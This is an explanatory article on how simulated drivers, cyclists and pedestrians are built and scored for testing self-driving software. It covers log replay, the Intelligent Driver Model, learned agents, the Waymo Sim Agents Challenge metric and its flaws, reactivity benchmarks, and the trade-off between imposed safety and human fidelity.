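# Human fidelity and imposed safety in the simulated agents used to test autonomous systems

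## Testing autonomous systems against simulated people

Before a self-driving car carries passengers, its developers test the software on many simulated trips. Programs called simulated agents, or "sim agents" in the driving literature, play the drivers, cyclists and pedestrians it encounters. Developers of chatbots and other AI agents similarly have one language model play a customer whom another must serve. Simulated agents are often more careful or more polite than the people they represent, sometimes by design and sometimes as a side effect of the method.

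For example, a tested car might turn left across the path of an oncoming car that is 45 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The tested car needs four seconds to clear the lane. If the oncoming car keeps a steady speed, it arrives after three seconds and the two collide. If its driver instead reacts after one second and brakes at 4 m/s², it covers only 42 metres in those four seconds and stays three metres short of the tested car. The test records a crash in the first run and a completed turn in the second, although the tested car made the same decision, probably a bad one, in both.

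Some researchers build this uncertainty into the test. In the left-turn scenario of *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), oncoming cars may either hold their speed or yield, and the planner (the part of a self-driving system that decides where the car goes next) has to infer which they will do before it commits to the turn. The paper's planner had no collisions in 20 runs and got stuck once. One rival planner ran into deadlocks, and another waited when it could have gone. If every oncoming car had yielded, a planner that always pulled out would probably have looked as good as any of them.

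### Why developers test in simulation

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research institute RAND, shows that serious crashes are too rare for testers to rely on driving on real roads and counting them. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. If a fleet has a true death rate of F per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting F to the human rate and the chance to 5% gives n = 275 million miles. A fleet must cover that distance with no deaths before anyone can claim, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human one. Kalra and Paddock estimated that this would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below some limit, takes about 96 deaths. At the human rate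 that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

RAND's mileage estimates look less out of reach now than they did in 2016. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026, almost exactly RAND's lower bound. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. But this evidence came from cars already deployed on public roads, and Waymo treats it as a retrospective check on the separate process it uses to decide whether a release is ready. A developer planning to release new software next month cannot drive it 271 million miles first.

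### How a closed-loop test runs

A simulated driving test often starts from a recording. The public benchmark nuPlan, which Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, introduced, draws on 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. A test on it goes roughly like this:

1. The simulator picks a moment in a recording and places every road user where the recording has them.
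2. The planner receives the scene and returns a path for the tested car.
3. A controller converts that path into motion that a real car could manage, and the tested car moves a fraction of a second along it.
4. The simulated agents make their own moves over the same fraction of a second.
5. The simulator updates the scene and goes back to step 2, until time runs out.
6. A scoring program marks the run. In nuPlan a serious enough collision that was the tested car's fault multiplies the score by zero, while comfort and speed-limit compliance only shift an average.

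*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduces a competition to encourage better simulated agents. The simulation loop runs ten times a second for eight seconds, with up to 128 road users in the scene.

In closed-loop simulation, the tested system's actions change what happens next. In an open-loop test, the recorded drive plays on unchanged, and the planner is scored on how close its proposed path is to the one the human driver took, so a mistake has no effect on later events. The Waymo competition excludes entries that compute each road user's full eight seconds in one step, because road users in such a simulation can't respond to what others do during that time.

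Step 4 is where the choice of simulated agent comes in.

### Replayed and rule-based agents

The simplest choice is log replay, in which each agent repeats its recorded movements whatever the tested car does. While the tested car drives much as the human did in the recording, this is about as realistic as simulation gets, because real people made the movements. The replay becomes less realistic when the tested car departs from the recording. If the human driver waited at a junction and the tested car goes, the oncoming car continues through the space the tested car now occupies. Even stopping slightly early can cause a rear-end collision, because the driver behind had no reason to brake in the recording.

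Rule-based agents do react. The usual rule is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car ahead:

$$\dot v = a\,\big[\,1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}-(s^*/s)^{2}\,\big], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

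Here v̇ is the car's acceleration, v is its speed, and v₀ is the speed its driver would choose on an empty road. The bumper-to-bumper gap to the car ahead is s, and Δv is the speed at which that gap is closing. The driver's desired gap, s\*, has three parts: a standstill distance s₀, a distance that grows with speed through the time headway T, and an extra allowance when the car is catching up. The maximum acceleration is a, the comfortable braking rate is b, and the exponent δ sets how acceleration falls as the car nears v₀. The first two terms in the bracket bring the car to v₀, and the last one brakes it.

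Treiber and colleagues used a = 0.73 m/s², b = 1.67 m/s², T = 1.6 s, v₀ = 120 km/h and δ = 4. With those values and s₀ = 2 m, a car doing 15 m/s, 30 metres behind another doing 10 m/s, has a desired gap of 2 + 24 + 34 = 60 metres, twice the actual one. The bracket then comes to about 1 − 0.04 − 4 = −3.04, so the car brakes at 2.2 m/s², which is ordinary braking. If both cars were doing 15 m/s, the desired gap would be 26 metres and the follower would speed up very slightly.

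Now let the slower car be the tested car, cutting in only 10 metres ahead. The braking term grows to 36 and the formula calls for more than 25 m/s², over two and a half times the acceleration of gravity and far beyond what a road car can do. Steady braking at 1.25 m/s² would have been enough to avoid contact. A simulator can cap the figure, but the tendency is clear enough: an IDM driver gives way at once and generously. (Treiber and colleagues count it among the model's advantages that it is accident-free.)

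The formula covers only a car ahead, so for the left turn someone has to decide when a car crossing the lane starts to count as being ahead. nuPlan offers both log replay and IDM traffic, but its IDM agents are all vehicles. Pedestrians and cyclists stay on log replay because, as Karnchanachari and colleagues explain, their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". A single test can therefore contain cars that brake for whatever is in front of them, along with pedestrians and cyclists who don't react to anything.

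Montali and colleagues (2023) wrote that log-replay agents "heavily overestimate the aggressiveness of real actors", since nothing will make them leave their recorded route, while IDM agents are "overly accommodating and reactive". They gave this as a reason for holding the competition but did not measure it there. The left-turn and cut-in examples make both claims plausible, and the criticism still applies widely. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, report that popular simulators such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically use simple rules or replay for the surrounding cars.

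### Agents that learn

Imitation learning tries to get human behaviour from human data directly. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, starts from N recorded pairs of a situation xᵢ and the action uᵢ that a human driver took in it. Training then adjusts the parameters θ of a policy π (a function from situations to actions) to make the average mismatch as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\pi_\theta(x_i),u_i\big)$$

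where ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from the human's, for instance by the squared difference. In a closed loop the policy then chooses afresh at every step, so in principle the oncoming driver can brake for the turning car about when a person would.

A learned agent's small errors add up. A slightly wrong action leads to a slightly unfamiliar situation, where the next action is worse, until the agent is in a situation that no recording covers. Learned agents can also stay too close to the recorded path. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), a test of how well learned traffic models react, includes a case in which the tested car joins a main road from a ramp earlier than it did in the recording, so the car behind has to yield. Under one model, TrajTok, the car behind slowed in time. Under another, CTG, it stayed close to its recorded path and hit the tested car. Under a third, CATK, it braked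 too little. A tester who had only the CTG result might look for a fault in the tested car.

Reinforcement learning needs no recorded actions to copy. The agent tries actions in the simulator, and training strengthens whatever earns more reward, such as points for reaching a destination and a penalty for each collision. In self-play, copies of one policy control all the agents, and the policy improves by interacting with itself repeatedly. An agent trained this way can become a very competent driver by the standard of its reward, but it may not drive like a person, because the reward need not measure how humanlike its driving is. For example, two copies meeting at a left turn might settle who goes first by a convention that no human driver follows.

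Imposed safety is any design choice that makes simulated agents cause less harm than their training data or model would otherwise produce. For agents that learn, designers can add a heavier collision penalty or a filter that rejects dangerous moves. Imposed safety reduces fidelity, meaning closeness to the behaviour of the people represented, whenever those people are less careful than the agent. Its effect on the test is less clear. If the oncoming driver always brakes, the test is too easy, because the tested car can pass even if it makes a reckless turn. If the tested car would have waited for a clear road anyway, the extra caution changes nothing. A hesitant agent can also make the test harder by stopping where a person would have driven through, so that the tested car has to decide whether to go first.

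### Finding faults and estimating risk

That depends partly on what the test is for. Some tests look for faults by checking whether the system fails in any situation that could really occur. Others estimate risk, meaning how often the system will cause or suffer harm in normal use.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving program, both ways in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. They first examined 14 driving skills in prepared scenarios, similar to a licence test, and the program passed six. For the unprotected left turn, they generated 91 cases and ran each three times, and a single collision was enough to fail the skill. Autoware.Universe failed, colliding in seven of the 273 runs (2.56%). These collisions establish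 that the software has a fault, but the rate doesn't predict how often it would crash when turning left in Ann Arbor, because the testers sampled high-risk cases more densely than ordinary ones.

To estimate the risk, they simulated continuous traffic in which human drivers crash about as often as real ones, 2.93 times per million miles compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Waiting for dangerous situations to arise naturally in this traffic would take too long, so they made hazardous moves by the surrounding cars more frequent and then corrected the result for the increase. They estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

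The same runs also exposed a fault that nobody had been looking for. The software failed to get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly, which its developers then fixed. One simulation can therefore be used both to find faults and to estimate risk, but the oncoming driver has to be simulated differently for each. A driver who refuses to brake is useful for finding faults even if only one person in a thousand would behave that way. To estimate risk, the simulated driver has to refuse as often as real drivers do. If it refuses every time, the estimated crash rate is too high, and if it never refuses, the estimate misses every crash that such drivers would have caused.

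## What it means for a simulated driver to behave like a human

A simulated driver can match the statistics of human driving without reproducing the reasons behind them. Suppose one driver in ten brakes late for a car turning across the road because they are looking at a phone. A developer could build an agent that brakes late at random, one time in ten, and over thousands of junctions its braking times would match those of real traffic. But if the tested car sounds its horn, a real driver looks up and brakes, while the simulated driver does not react.

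Fidelity can mean at least three things. Distributional realism means that behaviours occur as often in simulation as they do among human drivers, so that speeds, following distances and collision rates match. Reactivity means that an agent responds plausibly when the tested car departs from the recorded drive, for instance by pulling out where the human driver waited. Fidelity to causes means that an agent slows, yields or fails to yield for the same reasons people do, such as a parked van blocking the view.

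A simulated driver can have one of these kinds of fidelity and entirely lack another. Log replay reproduces human movements but does not react to other vehicles, while IDM reacts but does not match the statistics of human driving. Fidelity to causes is the hardest to check, because recordings show what drivers did but rarely why. The survey by Rahmani and colleagues covers models that build in theories of human attention and risk perception separately from the much larger body of work that learns only from recorded movements.

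### How the Waymo challenge scores realism

The best-known test of distributional realism is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Montali and colleagues call agents realistic if they match the actual distribution of scenarios in real driving. Nobody can write that distribution down, and each recording shows only one of the futures that could have followed from its first second. The challenge therefore works backwards from the recording and asks how probable the simulated agents make the future that really happened. The original version works like this:

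1. An entrant's software receives a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded movement. It simulates the next eight seconds 32 times from the same starting point.
2. The scoring program takes nine measurements of each road user it scores. Four describe motion: speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration. Three describe other road users: the distance to the nearest one, whether there is a collision, and the time until the agent would hit the one it is following if both kept their speed. The last two are the distance to the road edge and whether the agent leaves the road.
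3. For each measurement, the program sorts the values from all 32 runs into a histogram. A measurement taken at every step, such as speed, gives 32 × 80 = 2,560 values per road user.
4. The program looks up the recorded value in the histogram. If the real car was doing 9 m/s at some moment, and 640 of the 2,560 simulated speeds fall into the same bin, the likelihood at that moment is 0.25.
5. It averages these likelihoods over time and then combines the nine measurements into one score.

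The average over time is a geometric one. If p_t is the likelihood at step t, and the recording has valid data at T steps, the result for one measurement is

$$m=\exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\log p_t\right)$$

The final score is a weighted sum over the nine measurements j, averaged over the N scenarios i:

$$\mathcal{M}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{9}w_j\,m_{i,j},\qquad \sum_{j}w_j=1$$

To promote safety, Montali and colleagues gave collisions and road departures twice the weight of the other measurements, so each accounts for about 18% of the score.

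Collisions need only two bins, since a run either has a collision or doesn't. If the real car had no collision and eight of the 32 runs do, the likelihood of the real outcome is about 0.75. The program adds a count of 0.1 to every bin, so an event missing from all 32 runs gets a very small probability rather than zero.

An agent does badly on this score if its runs vary too little. One of Waymo's baseline models scored 11% better when its 32 runs varied than when it repeated its single most likely prediction 32 times. A score based only on the distance between the simulated and recorded paths would penalize an agent for turning right where the human turned left, although both may be good driving.

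Even an exact copy of the recording scores less than 1. A car that pulls away from a traffic light passes through many speeds in eight seconds, so the copies' speeds fall into many bins, and the likelihood of any one speed is well below 1. Waymo calls this copy the logged oracle and treats its score as the practical ceiling.

### The leaderboard, then and now

In the 2023 results, the logged oracle scored 0.722 and the best entry, MVTE, scored 0.645. Agents that kept their last speed and heading scored 0.287.

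These figures are out of date because the metric has changed, and a score from 2023 can't be compared with one from 2026. Waymo's *Sim Agents* page describes a 2025 version that adds a tenth measurement, whether a vehicle passes a red light, and limits the time-to-collision measurement to vehicles. Waymo has also smoothed the estimates of speed and acceleration.

Under the newer version of the metric, the top entries are almost level. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) reports 0.7865 for its own model, 0.7864 for DecompGAIL, 0.7858 for SMART-R1, 0.7852 for TrajTok and 0.7846 for CATK. The ceiling, which is the score an exact copy of the recording would get, is less certain. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists this oracle score as 0.833 beside entries from the 2025 leaderboard, but takes it from a 2024 paper, so it may belong to an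 older version of the metric. If it is roughly right, the best models are within 0.05 of the ceiling.

The recordings give one reason to doubt that simulating human drivers is a nearly solved problem.

### Collisions that never happened

In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse examined 5,000 random scenarios from Waymo's training data and found that the scoring software marks 4.2% of recorded paths as containing a collision and 16.3% as containing a road departure. Lu and colleagues report a similar rate of road departures, about 17%, in the same dataset.

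Cornelisse considers the collisions almost certainly labelling errors, since the data show ordinary driving. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers about 0.06 miles in a nine-second clip. If 4.2% of such clips contained a collision, cars would crash about once every mile and a half. In the Michigan records mentioned earlier, they crash about once every 330,000 miles. More likely, the tracking software draws its boxes slightly too large or slightly out of place, so that two of them overlap. Waymo now uses rounded outlines instead of rectangles to check for collisions, which should remove some of these errors. The road departures are harder to judge from the numbers, because cars do sometimes pull off the mapped road, but Cornelisse counts them as false positives too.

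Such errors matter because collisions and road departures each make up a quarter of the score in the version that Cornelisse analysed. Cornelisse compared two imaginary drivers on 5,000 scenarios. The first copies the recorded paths exactly, including any collisions and departures the software detects in them. The second follows the same paths, but Cornelisse set its collision and departure measurements to zero, as if it never hit anything or left the road. The second driver scored 0.72, which would have put it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

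The similarity between this 0.72 and the logged oracle's 0.722 in 2023 is a coincidence. The oracle copied every recorded collision label, and 0.722 was the highest score anyone could expect under that year's rules. Cornelisse's driver ignored the labels and was scored under later rules, where an exact copy of clean recordings gets 0.82.

Errors in a minority of the labels probably lower a faultless driver's score so much because of how the metric combines likelihoods. When a recording has a collision label and none of the 32 runs contains a collision, the likelihood is about 0.003. *RLFTSim* (2026), which describes a method for tuning agents towards a higher score, defines the metric as a weighted sum of geometric means, and a geometric mean drops sharply when any of its terms is close to zero.

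Cornelisse found other oddities by adding artificial collisions to exact copies of clean recordings. One collision in each of the 32 copies brought the score down from 0.82 to 0.57. A collision at every time step of a single copy hardly changed it, because the program only registers whether a run contains a collision, regardless of when or how often. If a recording has one false collision label, an agent that crashes continually can outscore an agent that drives cleanly.

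### Whether simulated drivers should make mistakes

Cornelisse proposes taking safety out of the realism score. For ordinary driving, avoiding collisions and staying on the road would become hard constraints, and a separate score would measure how humanlike the agent's driving is.

There is experimental support for keeping the two apart. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained driving policies by self-play, with a simple reward for safe arrival. In one version they added a penalty whenever the policy's choices moved away from those of a small imitation model, which they had trained on only 30 minutes of human driving. They then compared both with SMART-tiny, an imitation model trained on 52 days of it:

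| Policy | Realism score | At-fault collisions with replayed humans |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 0.680 | 2.1% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | 0.725 | 0.7% |
| SMART-tiny (imitation) | 0.755 | 1.6% |

The most realistic policy by Waymo's metric was not the safest. It also did badly when copies of it drove every car in the scene, with 6.1% of them colliding, compared with 0.2% for self-play with human data. The human data made self-play policies more humanlike, mainly by slowing them down. Policies trained by self-play alone finished their trips in 38 steps on average and drove through narrow gaps. Those trained with the added human-data penalty took 64 steps, kept longer following distances and yielded more at junctions.

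Montali and colleagues instead define realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour, including mistakes. Several challenge entries removed collisions, which Montali and colleagues regard as cutting off the tail of that distribution. They point out that distracted drivers exist and that a poor planner should sometimes collide with simulated agents. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for planners, takes a similar but looser view. It accepts traffic agents that sometimes drive in the wrong lane or fail to complete a left turn, because a robust planner should cope with imperfect traffic.

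Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different uses in mind. Cornelisse is mainly concerned with policies that will drive real cars, which should not reproduce human crashes, but adds that many of the criticisms also apply to simulated agents, which must be controllable and easy to interpret as well as realistic. Montali and colleagues are concerned with agents that stand in for the public. A hard constraint against collisions would make such agents unfit for estimating risk.

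Simulated drivers can make human mistakes without reproducing labelling errors. An agent that reproduced all the collision labels in Waymo's data would drive far worse than the public, and its mistakes would happen where the tracking software made errors rather than where people lose concentration. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* also does not show that its agents make the kinds of mistakes people make. Those mistakes may help to find faults in a planner, but they can't be used to estimate risk.

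### What eight-second clips can show about rare errors

Even with perfect labels, the challenge could provide almost no information about how often simulated drivers crash. Its test set has 44,920 scenarios of eight simulated seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. If every scene contained the maximum of 128 road users, all of them cars doing 25 miles per hour, they would cover about 320,000 miles. At Michigan's rate of three crashes per million miles, the whole test set would contain about one real crash. The true number must be lower, since most scenes are less crowded, many cars are parked, and the clips come from overlapping stretches of the same recordings.

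Even with 32 runs per scene, a leaderboard of this kind can't distinguish a driver who never crashes from one who crashes a thousand times as often as the average person. A human driver's chance of crashing in any given eight seconds at that speed is about one in six million, so an agent that crashed a thousand times as often would crash about once in 6,000 clips. With collisions making up a quarter of the score, it would score about 0.00004 points lower than an agent that never crashes. The gap between the top two models in Pourkeshavarz and colleagues' comparison is 0.0001, more than twice that difference.

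Short clips show the ordinary behaviour that precedes some crashes, such as close following, hard braking and small gaps at junctions. This behaviour is common enough to measure, and an agent that doesn't reproduce it is unlikely to crash as humans do. But reproducing it isn't enough, because whether a close call becomes a crash depends on what the driver does in the last second or two. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset has few examples of rare situations in real driving. They suggest searching the recordings for more close calls and collisions, or starting some simulations from artificially difficult positions. Either would give the agents more dangerous situations to respond to, but, as with the left-turn tests at Mcity, the resulting crash rate wouldn't apply to ordinary traffic. Making simulated drivers crash at the human rate requires calibrating them against crash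 records.

### When the tested car leaves the recording

The Waymo challenge is also a weak test of reactivity. Its rules require separate policies for the tested car and for everyone else, so that developers could in principle swap in new driving software. But each entrant supplies both policies and scores well by keeping all the cars, including the tested one, close to the recording. Montali and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it would be valuable to test the entries with an outside driving policy.

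*ReactSim-Bench* does this with 2,636 scenarios from nuPlan. It uses a planner to propose new paths for the tested car and rules to discard those that stay too close to the recording, leave the road or cause no conflict. A manual check then removed conflicts that other drivers could not reasonably avoid. The tested car mainly changes its speed in 937 scenarios, its position across the road in 900, and its direction in 799. If the other cars replay their recorded movements, at least one hits the tested car in 83% of the scenarios.

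The benchmark then compares six learned models in two conditions. In one, the model drives every car, as in the Waymo challenge. In the other, the tested car follows its new path regardless of what the model predicts. The collision figures are the average number of simulated agents per scenario that hit the tested car and were at fault.

| Model | Average distance from recorded path | Collisions, model drives every car | Collisions, tested car on a new path |
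|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.010 | 0.141 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CATK | 0.80 m | 0.010 | 0.143 |

The three models that stay closest to the recordings seem almost free of collisions when they drive every car. When the tested car drives independently of them, their collisions increase 11- to 15-fold. MTR strays three times as far from the recorded paths but reacts about as well as those three models. TrajTok won the Waymo challenge in 2025, and SMART won it in 2024.

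When a model drives every car, whatever it predicts for the tested car comes true, and it can keep two cars from colliding by moving both. It loses this advantage in a real test, where an outside planner drives the tested car. The model then controls only the other cars, and its prediction for the tested car may be wrong.

How often a simulated driver should revise its plans depends on how it is evaluated. *ReactSim-Bench* found that revising more than once a second generally improves reactions, because the agents see sooner what the car under test is doing. On the Waymo challenge, frequent revision can lower the score, since small errors build up with every new plan. Waymo's own baseline dropped from 0.575 to 0.338 when it planned ten times a second instead of twice. A developer who tunes an agent for the leaderboard may therefore make it slower to respond to the car under test.

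*ReactSim-Bench* can't compare the agents with humans, because there is no record of what people would have done when the tested car took these new paths. It counts collisions, near-collisions and violations of road rules and physics. An agent that braked early and firmly for everything would do very well, although critics fault IDM for the same accommodating behaviour. A low collision count shows that an agent reacts safely, but a real driver might have reacted later or not at all.

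### The agents that matter to the tested car

*Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) makes a smaller change to the usual test. The tested car repeats exactly what its human driver did in the recording, while a learned model controls everyone else. Even in this setup, which should be easy, one example ends in a collision. The tested car stops when a traffic light turns yellow, as it did in reality, but the model, TrafficBots V1.5, had predicted that it would drive on, and the car behind runs into it. Training a planner in this simulation would teach it not to stop at junctions.

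A model failed a scenario if its realism score fell by more than 0.05 when the tested car was taken out of its control. TrafficBots V1.5 scored 0.662 on realism and failed in 16.7% of the scenarios. GUMP scored higher, at 0.702, but failed in 35.6%. SMART scored highest, at 0.746, and failed in 0.6%.

Schofield and colleagues attribute SMART's success to its training. SMART learned from recorded situations one step at a time, whereas TrafficBots and GUMP learned by simulating whole scenes in which they controlled every car, and so came to depend on that control. SMART's collisions rose elevenfold in *ReactSim-Bench*, but the two results are compatible because the studies test different abilities. If the tested car repeats its recorded path, an agent can avoid it by staying close to its own recorded path, which SMART does well. If the tested car takes a new path, the agent's recorded path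 may lead to a collision.

Schofield and colleagues found a simple partial remedy. During training, they gave each road user a 10% chance of following its recorded path instead of the model's choice. This cut TrafficBots' failure rate from 16.7% to 7.2% but slightly lowered its realism score, from 0.662 to 0.655, so a comparison on realism alone would have favored the version that failed more often.

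The Waymo challenge scores only some of the road users in each scene, and these don't always include the ones that influence the tested car. Schofield and colleagues therefore also scored "causal agents", road users whose presence directly affects what the tested car does, such as a pedestrian it has to wait for. For TrafficBots, taking away control of the tested car shifted the realism score of the causal agents by 0.042 on average, 68% more than the 0.025 shift for the road users that the challenge scores. With both groups included, the failure rate rose to 24.8%.

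So the errors are concentrated among the agents that matter most to a test. A car two streets away can behave unrealistically without affecting the planner, but an oncoming driver at a left turn can decide the result. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) addresses the narrow selection of agents by reporting collisions and rule violations for every moving road user alongside the official score. This catches bad behaviour anywhere in the scene but gives the distant car the same weight as the oncoming one.

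### Learning the response without the cause

An agent with better reactions may still not act for human reasons. The input to most learned agents is a map with moving boxes on it. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues give the example of a driver who slows down near a blind junction. The driver slows down because a wall or hedge hides the side road, but no box represents the wall or hedge. A model trained on boxes can learn that cars tend to slow down at such places, but not why.

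*AutoWorld* also receives data from lidar, a laser scanner that records the shapes around the car. In nuPlan scenes where many road users were hidden from the recording car, a comparison model that used only boxes and maps had a collision rate of 58%. Adding lidar data directly lowered the rate to 43%, and *AutoWorld*, which uses lidar to predict how the whole scene will develop, lowered it to 15%. Information about what blocks the view evidently helps reduce collisions. When an outside planner drove the tested car on nuPlan, *AutoWorld*'s agents still collided with it in 10% to 13% of cases, depending on the planner.

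But the lidar is on the recording car, so it shows what that car could see, not what the other drivers could see. Fewer collisions are also only indirect evidence about what causes an agent's behavior, since an agent could avoid collisions by being cautious everywhere. A direct test would change the cause and leave the rest of the scene alone, for example by removing the hedge and checking whether the simulated driver still slows down.

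## How simulated agents are made safer, and what that costs in fidelity

Making a simulated driver crash less often can make it more or less like a human driver, depending on which crashes are removed. Suppose a learned agent approaches a queue at a junction, misjudges the distance by half a metre and hits the last car, where almost any person would have stopped in time. Removing that crash makes the agent more realistic. But if the agent hits the car because it is imitating a driver who is looking at a phone, removing the crash makes it less realistic, since people occasionally do crash this way.

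Nearly all the collisions in learned traffic are ones that human drivers would not have had. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) reports that two leading entries in Waymo's 2024 challenge, BehaviorGPT and VBD, collided in 5–6% of scenarios and left the road in 6–12%. At Michigan's crash rate, a scene with the maximum of 128 road users, all of them cars travelling at 25 miles per hour, would have a crash about once in 47,000 eight-second runs. The models' rate is more than 2,000 times as high. Michigan's rate comes from police records, which miss many minor collisions, but the paper also cites a much higher human rate of one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco, and the models collide about a hundred times as often as that.

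Removing most of an imitation model's collisions can therefore make it more realistic. But the software detects only that two vehicles have touched, not whether a person might have made the same mistake, so most safety methods treat every collision alike. They remove few crashes of the kind people have, because the training recordings contain hardly any, but they can remove the ordinary behaviour that leads up to them, such as following too closely or braking late.

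### Rules and safety filters

Montali and colleagues point out that agents which never move will have a collision rate of zero, so the rate alone can't measure realism.

The IDM formula keeps a car from hitting the one ahead in the same lane, but that guarantee doesn't extend to places where paths cross. *Exploring the trade off between human driving imitation and safety* (Koeberle, Sabatini and colleagues, 2022) adapts IDM for a roundabout in Germany. The adapted agent takes every vehicle in a 60-degree cone ahead, projects its position and speed onto the agent's own path, and follows the nearest one as if it were directly in front. In tests on 128 recorded scenes of 15 seconds each, with the other cars on log replay, the agent collided in 24% of scenes. Some of these collisions were unavoidable because replayed cars can't brake, but in 11% of the scenes the agent hit something in front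 of it.

Bitzer (2025) writes in *Analyzing Closed loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models* that most deployed driver models are rule-based and can't capture behaviour outside their rules. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) has terms for the gap and the closing speed but none for attention. When an IDM car crashes, it is because the rule didn't cover the geometry of the situation. Human drivers would probably crash in different situations.

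A designer can also put a rule on top of a learned agent. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022) describes a filter that compares each manoeuvre with all the positions the surrounding cars could reach over the next few seconds. The filter rates the manoeuvre by its most dangerous moment, so it can guarantee that the manoeuvres it allows are safe.

How human a filtered agent looks depends on what the designer assumes other drivers might do. Someone who turns left across an oncoming car relies on that car not speeding up. A filter that assumes the car might accelerate fully would make the agent wait for a much longer gap than most people do. If the filter assumes gentler driving, the agent accepts a gap like the one a person would, but the safety guarantee holds only while the other drivers drive gently.

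### Training data with almost no crashes

Imitation learning unintentionally leaves out human crashes. Rahmani and colleagues note that good recordings are usually missing for rare edge cases, which matter most in safety testing. A model trained on crash-free driving often drives much less safely than people, because no recording shows how to get out of a dangerous situation. In the roundabout scenes, a policy that Koeberle and colleagues trained by behaviour cloning on crash-free data collided 86% of the time.

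Better training can prevent some collisions and road departures without any safety rule. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation* (2018) found that policies trained one car at a time often collided or left the road when several drove together. Training them together reduced both problems and brought their paths closer to those of human drivers.

### Discarding runs that collide

Some developers filter collisions out of the agent's predictions without changing the agent itself. Montali and colleagues describe two entries in the 2023 Waymo challenge that did this. MTR+++ predicted several possible paths for each road user, then searched for a set of paths in which no two collided. CAD used rejection sampling, generating possible futures and discarding those that contained a collision.

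MVTE, which learned in closed-loop simulation, had a better collision score (0.893) than MTR+++ (0.861) or CAD (0.568). One of Waymo's own baselines, an ordinary prediction model that revised its plans twice a second, also scored higher than both, at 0.870.

Where pruning works, it reduces late braking as well as crashes. Suppose the tested car turns left across an oncoming driver in each of 100 runs. Ten of these drivers brake late, as in the earlier phone example, and five of the ten hit the tested car. Deleting the five crashes leaves 95 runs, in which five drivers brake late. The share of late braking falls from 10% to 5.3%, so simulated drivers now brake late about half as often as real ones.

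The deleted runs may also contain the tested car's own mistakes. In this example, the car chose to turn. If it had turned so recklessly that 90 of the 100 runs ended in a crash, pruning would still have removed every crash. Montali and colleagues warn that a method such as CAD, which prunes after the fact, can delete collisions that the tested car caused and make it look better than it is. The result would be just as misleading if the agents copied human traffic perfectly.

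A milder method makes colliding runs less likely without forbidding them. *AutoWorld*, the lidar-based model, generates a batch of candidate runs and makes them differ from one another. It also gives each candidate a quality weight, which is lower if the candidate collides, leaves the road or moves in a way no real vehicle could. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues report a collision rate of 8.14% on nuPlan, compared with 23.91% for OMEGA, which they call the next-best method, although GUMP's rate is slightly lower at 23.81%. *AutoWorld* also came closest to the recordings in how strongly and abruptly its vehicles accelerated, with a distance of 0.266 from the human distribution, against 0.318 for the nearest rival.

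The quality weights probably account for only a small part of this. In a separate nuPlan experiment, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues steered one agent towards the tested car and counted all the other, unintended collisions. *AutoWorld*'s rate of these collisions was 9.42% without the special sampling and 7.03% with it, compared with 23.68% for the rival model Nexus. Most of the advantage was present without the weighting, so it seems to come from a better model of the scene. If so, *AutoWorld* mainly avoids collisions that people would also have avoided, and there is little reason to think this reduces its fidelity.

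### Penalising collisions in training

An agent can also learn to avoid collisions if its training penalizes them. *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (2019) added such a penalty to imitation learning. Its agents collided and drove off the road less often, and their lane changes and the spacing between vehicles became closer to those of human traffic. *LitSim* (2024) also combines imitation with reinforcement learning and reports that its agents reproduce human reactions such as emergency braking.

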